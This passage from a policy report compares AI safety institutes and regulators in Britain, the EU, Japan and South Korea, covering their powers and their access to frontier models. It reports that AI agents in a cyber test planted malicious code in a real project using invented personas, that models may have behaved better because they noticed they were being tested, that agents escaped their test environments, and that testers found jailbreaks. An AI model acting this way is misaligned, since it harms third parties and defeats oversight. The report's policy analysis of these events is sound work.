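At first, the institute had trouble getting the access that companies had promised. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported early in 2024 that it had started doing so. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, but its first published results, released that month, came from models that were already available to the public. Jackson reported an early example of the access it wanted: Anthropic's policy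 head, Jack Clark, said the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June.

By 2026 the institute had access to unreleased models that almost nobody else outside the United States could see. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that few others had seen Mythos and Fable before their launch, and that the institute's early access had helped to identify risks.

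The public seldom learns which companies have refused the institute access. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government doesn't give a running commentary on the models being tested. This discretion may make companies more comfortable, but it also protects any company that refuses from public scrutiny.

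### What it finds

In April 2026 the institute tested Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The following month a newer version finished it in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

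The institute said it couldn't be sure that Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. The company in the invented water utility case raised the same objection. The institute has begun building harder tests with active defences, but it published its findings without waiting for those tests. Within days, ministers cited those findings in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). Businesses could start strengthening their defences even though Britain had no power over Anthropic. Ball and Frazier want CAISI's findings to be useful in much the same way.

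The institute has also bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, but Computer Weekly reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers' work probably helped strengthen the safeguards. In recent safety documents, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the institute with finding several flaws, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its pre-deployment tests have found dozens.

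The institute's August 2026 report described 19 unsanctioned actions that its staff recorded in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test in late July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also overstepped. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake people to persuade the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

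The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' cyber safeguards, so its own test put a stranger's software at risk. Congress should consider this before requiring CAISI to test every dangerous model on a small budget. But the institute did publish the incident and kept investigating. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

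Anthropic also investigated, and both it and the institute found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been better at noticing a test. The second possibility is much more worrying, and without the institute's work the public would have had only Anthropic's interpretation of the evidence.

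### Why the institute didn't get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times, which first reported this, said that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

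Anthropic gave no public reason. Its launch post said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and foreign partners as soon as possible, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of Politico's reporting. But Ticong points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and that the institute was still allowed to test it.

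British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, but later evidence points more to the American government. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. An American official cited security, saying Washington wanted to protect its own systems before sharing the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official as adding that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

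If that is true, the policy covered Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states directly that the request led Anthropic to withhold it. But the request became public more than three weeks after the launch, in stories prompted by newer models, and nobody has published evidence that Anthropic received it before 1 September. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't fit this explanation well. OpenAI had submitted Astra to the voluntary federal review, and US agencies may have had no objection to sharing it because they had already finished reviewing it. Pressure from Washington is still the most likely explanation, but it is an inference.

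Within about two weeks, reporting on the next launches contradicted another explanation, that Anthropic had made a single decision about one unusual model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* had suggested that the next launch would settle the question. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new GPT-6 models. Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute wouldn't get those either.

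Only the timing supports the suspicion that Anthropic was punishing the institute for embarrassing it weeks earlier. The August report also criticised OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI later submitted Astra. Anthropic was also publishing unflattering results of its own, including that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs in one simulation and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. A more mundane possibility is that the July incident disrupted testing, since Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards. That wouldn't explain why American testers got the model, unless the pause applied only to some testers.

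In October the White House dropped its request, after lobbying by Narayan. Companies could now share models with the institute without going against the White House, but they still didn't have to. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

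Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. But a British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations, so a testing requirement for models sold in Britain wouldn't have applied. A broader requirement would have forced Anthropic to choose between British law and the White House. A law passed by Congress wouldn't have this problem, because the companies are American. CAISI can learn from the episode that good funding and a strong scientific reputation don't guarantee access, even with a company that has cooperated for years.

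### The debate over legal powers

The governing Labour Party once promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, as science secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants UK AISI to become a regulator. In January 2026, speakers in Parliament were still complaining that the rules hadn't appeared, according to Westminster Brief. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). This resembles Kratsios's plan for sector regulators and has the same weakness.

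The case for giving the institute powers rests on two gaps. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute can't make a company engage with it, and can only advise if it finds a serious risk. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer in a June 2026 Lords debate called for AI principles to be put into law, and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI's effects on society, in support of legislation. The government replied by pointing to its Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test products in "sandboxes" (controlled trials under relaxed rules). Sandboxes may help businesses, but they have little to do with whether anyone can inspect a frontier model.

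The incidents of that summer put more pressure on ministers. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. On 14 September, days after the news about Mythos 5.1, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, so the call wasn't a reaction to Anthropic. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, but it also objected that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block releases that pose unacceptable risks.

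A second committee addressed the institute's position more directly in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to access models or halt their deployment. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit a release and pause risky training. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

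The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends keeping the two roles apart, because becoming a regulator would threaten UK AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. It still supports a narrow law on frontier AI. ControlAI would combine the roles. The advantage is that the people making decisions would understand the tests, whereas a separate regulator would first have to hire such people or borrow them from UK AISI.

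Separating the advisory and regulatory roles may protect candour less than supporters hope. If UK AISI's results went straight to a regulator that could ban the model, the company's lawyers would treat the institute as part of the regulator, even if the two were formally separate. The separation would need to keep information that companies volunteer from reaching the regulator, and to give the regulator a legal right to obtain its own evidence.

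Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree international principles before bringing in a British AI bill. On 30 November he told MPs that AI was at a tipping point, relying on advice from UK AISI that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He had the institute publish its briefing letter to him, a few months after the White House ordered CAISI to stop publishing its reports. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which would include openness about risks, quick reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts.

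There is a good argument for this order, because Britain can't easily control companies based in America and China, and common rules would avoid a dispute with Washington. But the summit where Burnham hopes to sign the compact isn't until November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and President Trump has already dismissed the need for international guardrails. The business committee warned that pursuing an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing.

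## The EU AI Office: a regulator with testing powers

The EU AI Office has most of the powers that people propose giving CAISI. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, fine them and have a model taken off the market. Europe's experience should help show whether companies stop cooperating with a regulator, but the powers are only four months old, and the Commission has not yet publicly used the stronger ones.

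### From a request to a recall

The mildest power is to request information. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer for the technical documents it has to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. The developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

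If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers such as cyber attacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The developer must give them access, including to the source code if the Commission asks for it.

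In the water utility case, a law requiring access only to "the model" would have let the company hand over the public version two days before launch. The Commission seems to have foreseen this. Its procedural rules of 20 July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it specify which parts of the model it wants, when it must get them, and how fast the connection must be. It can ask for the weights and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must remove any constraints that would seriously hamper the evaluation, which presumably includes trained refusals. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch the testers. CAISI gets some of this access now, but only from companies that choose to offer it.

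Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. Oddly, a recall doesn't have to meet that condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". If the company offers to fix a systemic risk during talks, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. This is close to the gradual escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

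Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a company for refusing one. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for any company with turnover above €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same cap applies to breaking the Act's rules, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access and ignoring a requested measure. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower cap of 1% for withholding information or access.

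In the simple model of disclosure, penalties make companies more candid if they punish concealment but spare companies that report their own bad results. The Act punishes concealment but does not spare those companies. The Commission must take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine, but neither these four articles nor the July rules bar it from using information a company volunteers against that company. Under the July rules, even an invitation to a "structured dialogue", the Act's name for preliminary talks, restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, so a careful lawyer will treat those talks as part of the investigation.

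Companies get more protection than Anthropic had against the export controls in June. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can move faster and order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the Act.

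### Before a model is released

A developer doesn't need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but it has some duties before release. It must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's published answers about the Act. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says developers of very capable models must have outside experts test those models.

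It is less clear whether the AI Office can test a model itself at this stage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Many of the most alarming incidents of 2026, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, happened during companies' own tests.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that current rules don't cover the testing phase. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects this, saying the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that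 the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

No court has settled the question. The Commission's position seems easier to defend when the developer later sells the model in Europe, because the developer should have dealt with the risks by then. It is harder when the developer keeps the model for itself or offers it only to Americans, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

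If the company in the water utility case planned to sell its model in Europe, the AI Office would already know that the model existed. It could probably demand the company's tests of its filters and learn that two engineers had done them in one afternoon. Three weeks before the release, the company's lawyers could argue that the AI Office had no right to run its own tests yet. The Commission might still delay the release through interim measures, but it would first need evidence of a breach. Once the model was on sale, the AI Office could clearly test it and the Commission could seek a recall, but by then the criminal might have been using it for weeks.

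### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to meet them. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

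Christoph writes that, under its guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in companies that sign the code, while other companies should expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The Commission also considers commitments made in the code when it sets a fine. But it can still question companies that sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and both have received requests about safety.

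The EU code is voluntary, as were the White House commitments of 2023, but nobody had the job of checking those commitments. The AI Office can require a company to explain how it is meeting the legal duties that the code covers. The EU also combines a short legal duty with more detailed guidance, which partly answers the objection that AI changes too quickly for legislation.

### The wait for Mythos

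When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce any of this. Developers had been subject to the Act's duties since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office mostly held talks with them about how to comply. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, calls its approach then very cooperative. The AI Office depended on developers' goodwill for access to models as much as CAISI does.

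UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in April, but on 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee that voluntary talks with the company had not given the office access to the model. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic also declined to meet members of the Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier warned that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

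George Osborne, a former British chancellor who was leading OpenAI's discussions with the EU, wrote to the Commission that month to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI made the offer three months before the regulator gained the power to issue fines, which suggests that the company was not afraid of regulators. It also had a commercial reason to look more helpful than Anthropic.

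Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA in late May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the two sides then spent months arguing over what kind of access ENISA would get. American export controls interrupted the talks in June, and access for foreign institutions remained uncertain even after the Commerce Department withdrew the controls. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

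The enforcement powers may have helped to end the argument over terms, since ENISA got access to Mythos less than six weeks after they began. But Anthropic had already made its offer in May, and Clubic notes that the Commission didn't say whether pressure had secured the access. There is no public sign that the Commission used Article 92.

Anthropic gave its most sensitive model to ENISA, which helps Europe defend its computer systems and can't fine or otherwise punish an AI developer. That choice may support the candour argument. But OpenAI made its offer to the Commission itself, and ENISA was a natural choice for a model whose main danger was hacking.

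### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq, which publishes lawyers' commentary, gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. 24 August is more likely, because Mätzler's firm deals with the AI Office on developers' behalf and 29 August was a Saturday.

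The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the Act's rules for certain AI systems let a company ignore a simple request but allow it to be fined for a misleading answer. Under Article 91, which covers models, the developer "shall supply" the information, so a developer that treated the request as optional because of its title could be fined.

Virkkunen said about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty companies received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation. It did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed to the German news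 agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

Mondaq adds that the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. Taking part therefore seems to have helped companies avoid a request. A regulator can reward cooperation by not making formal demands, but CAISI can't do this because it has no power to make them.

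OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the August requests. The AI Office was still analysing their answers when it sent both companies further questions on 6 November about incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments. It asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

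This could mean that the companies were holding things back, which would support the view that regulators get less candour. Virkkunen offered another explanation, that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can't hand over information it doesn't have, even when the law requires it, but testers with access to the models and logs might find it. That is a reason to combine the power to ask questions with the staff and access to investigate.

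There is also some evidence of candour from the companies. On 31 July, two days before the powers began, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately briefed them on the summer's incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies knew the Commission would soon be able to fine them. However, the Act already required them to report serious incidents, so the briefings weren't purely voluntary.

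The Commission is planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it says only that it is assessing their replies. As of early December, it had not announced any evaluation, market restriction or fine under its new powers over models.

### Do regulators get less cooperation?

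UK AISI, an adviser, had access to Mythos in April, while the EU waited until September. Someone who wants CAISI to stay an adviser could reasonably cite this. The AI Office had no enforcement powers when Anthropic turned it down, but that doesn't defeat the argument, because everyone knew the powers were coming. Anything Anthropic showed the Commission in May might have helped the Commission build a case in August.

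Opposition from the US government explains much of what happened later, because the export controls complicated the talks with ENISA. UK AISI then also failed to get Mythos 5.1, even though it can't punish anyone. An EU official admitted to AFP, whose report The New Indian Express carried, that Europe could have similar trouble getting models in future. But the export controls can't explain what happened in April and May, before they existed.

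American hostility to EU regulation may also make companies more careful in dealing with the AI Office. In July the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. A developer that helps the AI Office find a serious problem may be drawn into a trade dispute. CAISI wouldn't create this problem by becoming a regulator, because it is part of the US government.

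The EU's lack of a track record is a more convincing explanation for what happened in the spring. Anthropic had worked with UK AISI for about two years, and the institute had helped improve its safeguards. The EU had no comparable record of testing frontier models. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing them. A company might well hesitate to give such an institution a powerful hacking tool. In terms of the disclosure model, Anthropic could expect less useful testing in return and perhaps a greater risk of a leak, whatever it thought about fines.

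The AI Office was also short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), fewer than four for each of the roughly ten developers it then questioned about safety. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* similarly counts 40 people working on AI safety in June. AFP put the whole office at about 125 staff in October, and the rest work on other parts of the Act. UK AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff. LaCasse cites a Politico report that AI Office officials thought it too small, and too low in the Commission's hierarchy, to handle a major crisis.

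AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Commission's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The organisation Pour Demain, in a report that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But the shortage of staff better explains why the AI Office hasn't tested much than why Anthropic refused it access, since OpenAI offered its model to the same understaffed Commission.

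Fear of regulation may still have been one of Anthropic's reasons, and the company hasn't explained its decision publicly. But comparing Britain with the EU can't separate the effect of that fear from the effects of a difference in experience and, later, of American restrictions that affected both. Comparing how the same companies treated the EU before and after 2 August is more useful. As far as outsiders can tell, they withheld less afterwards. ENISA got two models it hadn't had before, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered the questions they were legally required to answer. Their engineers may have become more guarded in conversation with the AI Office, but only the people in those conversations would know.

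If Congress wanted CAISI to be able to compel access, it could borrow the EU's description of access, which is more precise than anything in CAISI's published agreements. Finding people to use that access would be harder. By the Institute for Progress's cost estimates, CAISI's recent budgets would pay for about as many technical staff as the EU's evaluation unit had when it got its powers.

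## Japan and South Korea: advisory institutes beside national AI laws

The EU put its testers and enforcers in one office. Japan and South Korea each have an AI safety institute that only advises, and a national AI law that leaves any legal power to other parts of the government. Congress could copy this arrangement by keeping CAISI as it is and giving enforcement powers to another agency. But neither country has properly tested it yet, because Japan's law has no penalties and South Korea hasn't begun to impose its fines.

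### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan founded its AI safety institute (J-AISI) in 2024. The secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and takes instructions from the Cabinet Office and a dozen other ministries and agencies. According to its annual report, *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. The report lists about 60 staff for CAISI and about 200 for UK AISI, which fits Transformer's ratio of more than three to one.

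The institute says government pay makes it hard to hire AI specialists. It also says that because it is a "virtual" organisation spread over many bodies, its staff work under different rules on handling information and several layers of management, and it can't react quickly.

The AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. Its official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), doesn't mention the institute. Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures, and Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights and offers guidance and advice. A strategic headquarters of the prime minister and the whole cabinet can ask companies for help when it finds this "particularly necessary".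 The Act contains no penalty for companies that refuse.

The phrase "must cooperate" in Article 7 is stronger than a purely voluntary system needs. Universities only have to "endeavor" to cooperate. If the government made testing by the institute one of its measures, a developer would arguably have a legal duty to take part. But nobody could enforce that duty, and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes the Article 7 obligations as limited.

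In July 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced a review of the Act and related rules so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), a record from her office. By the autumn, the government was planning a working group to discuss amendments, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). On 27 November, when Japan had relied on a law without penalties for less than 18 months, Nippon.com published *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

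This is some evidence against relying on goodwill alone, but it doesn't prove that goodwill failed. Takaichi's stated reason was that capable models bring new risks, such as cyber attacks, and she didn't accuse developers of refusing to help. Fines for refusing or misleading testers would give Japan a form of compelled access, while fines only for something like spreading harmful deepfakes would leave the institute as dependent on developers as before.

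### What the Japanese institute has tested

Most of the institute's published work helps companies test their own systems. It has written guides on what to check and on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It revised the red-teaming guide after trying the method on a prototype. In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool with test data, and about ten companies joined a task force to discuss improvements. It has also published advice on responding to AI incidents and joined foreign institutes in testing exercises.

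This would probably be useful to a Japanese firm that wants to check a chatbot before releasing it to customers. It is very different from UK AISI's tests of particular frontier models.

The annual report contains no evidence that any developer, Japanese or American, had let the institute test a model before release. The institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but five months later it still wrote that Japan needed to look for ways to work with companies on safety evaluations, as the British and American institutes already did. It listed being able to evaluate models itself among its future plans.

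Japan did get access to one important model in June 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to the government and several banks. They were among about 150 new organisations given access in more than 15 countries, according to *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Japanese ministers welcomed the model as a way to protect banks and other computer systems, which is different from testing whether the model itself is safe. Diplomacy seems to have mattered more than the institute's memorandum in securing access. In Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama recalled that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said during a May visit that access would come within two weeks.

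In July the cabinet approved a revised national AI plan that is supposed to give the institute a larger role. According to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*, the draft put the institute in charge of evaluating models' cyber abilities and called for closer ties with developers and foreign governments to obtain the newest models. The government would use the results to press makers of IT products to fix their software faster. This resembles Ball and Frazier's proposal for CAISI. An AI developer has less reason to hide a dangerous ability if the government's first response is to press other companies to fix their software.

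However, closer ties may not be enough to get access to the models. Ross Kelly reported that, according to UK AISI's director, Anthropic made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 in September that no organisation outside the United States had access. That excludes the Japanese and South Korean institutes. In November, Japan planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*.

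### South Korea's law and its small fines

South Korea set up its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Unlike CAISI and the Japanese institute, the Korean institute has its own article in a statute. This is Article 12, in a chapter on promoting AI and building trust (official translation, Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], 2026). Articles 40 and 43 give the Ministry of Science and ICT the power to investigate and fine.

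It is less clear how much Article 12 lets the institute do. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the institute will oversee assessments of safety and trust. But *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the Act needs amending to authorise the institute to evaluate models already in use and publish its findings. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 dealt mainly with other matters, such as helping public bodies buy AI products. It is also unclear whether any Korean or American developer has given the institute a model before release.

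Article 32 of the Act sets safety duties for developers of the most powerful systems. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. Korean officials called these the world's first legal safety duties for frontier AI, although the EU's had applied since August 2025.

The ministry's draft decree applied these duties to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 order. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a system must also meet criteria that the minister sets based on the state of the technology and the degree of risk. The minister can therefore exempt a large but harmless model, but cannot add a smaller one that proves dangerous. ITIF wants to drop the threshold because it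 considers computing power a poor guide to risk.

The Korean law may cover more activity before a product goes on the market than the EU's does. It doesn't exempt research or testing at that stage, according to *Korea's New AI Law*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank ECIPE. The ministry would therefore have a better argument than the European Commission for investigating agents that escape during a company's own tests, if the law applied to that company and its model.

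The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, adds refusing a government inspection. The difference matters for compelled access, because if IAPP's list is complete, a company that refused an inspection would risk a fine only after disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation.

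Neglecting the safety duties isn't on IAPP's list either, so here too the ministry would have to give an order first. Ayres and Braithwaite would probably like this sequence, because it gives a company the chance to comply before anyone punishes it. They would like the last step less, because the ministry can order a company to suspend a service, which could shut the company out of a whole national market, but the fine for ignoring that order is about $20,000. The EU's maximum fine is never below €15 million, several hundred times as much. A frontier developer would worry more about the publicity or its Korean business customers than about the fine.

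Even these fines haven't started. When MSIT, the science ministry, announced the draft decree, it promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would help companies comply. It therefore won't fine anybody before late January 2027, and until then nobody will know how companies treat the institute when the ministry can fine them.

### Separating the tester from the enforcer

The split is meant to keep companies candid, as in the British proposals for UK AISI. Suppose the company with the water utility problem is Korean and its model falls under the safety duties. It has voluntarily given the institute a version without safeguards, and the institute gets the six-in-ten result.

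If the institute tells the ministry what it found when testing a model version that a company shared voluntarily, the company may not share such a version again, though without that report the ministry may not know that it should investigate. The Korean law partly solves this problem by requiring developers to send the results of their safety work directly to the ministry, which can then ask about that work without relying on anything the company gave the institute voluntarily. But if the ministry asks the day after the institute's test, the company will suspect that the institute reported the results.

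The two bodies are not entirely separate. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the Act makes the science minister responsible for establishing, designating or operating the institute. The same minister therefore oversees both the testers and the fines, much as the US Commerce Secretary oversees both CAISI and export controls.

The ministry also needs legal grounds to act. A model doesn't break the Korean law just by succeeding in six out of ten attacks, but the company might break it by handling the risk badly. For example, having two engineers test the filters in one afternoon might count as failing to assess the risk properly. The ministry can therefore enforce the law without first settling what success rate is too high, which helps while the science is immature. But a company could also assess the risk carefully, conclude that it was acceptable, and release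 the model.

The ministry needs someone who can tell careful work from hasty work. The institute's staff are the obvious people to ask, but if the ministry relies on them, the separation between the two bodies is mainly formal. Japan is already heading this way. J-AISI plans to give technical support to the government's studies under Article 16, including those on deepfakes and copyright. This does the institute little harm while the studies lead only to advice. Once Japan has penalties, the staff who ask a developer for voluntary cooperation may also be helping officials build a case against it.

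Alternatively, the enforcing agency could hire its own testers. That would protect the institute better, but it would mean paying for two teams of specialists when Japan has trouble filling one. In the United States, the second team would probably have to recruit from the same small group of people as CAISI.

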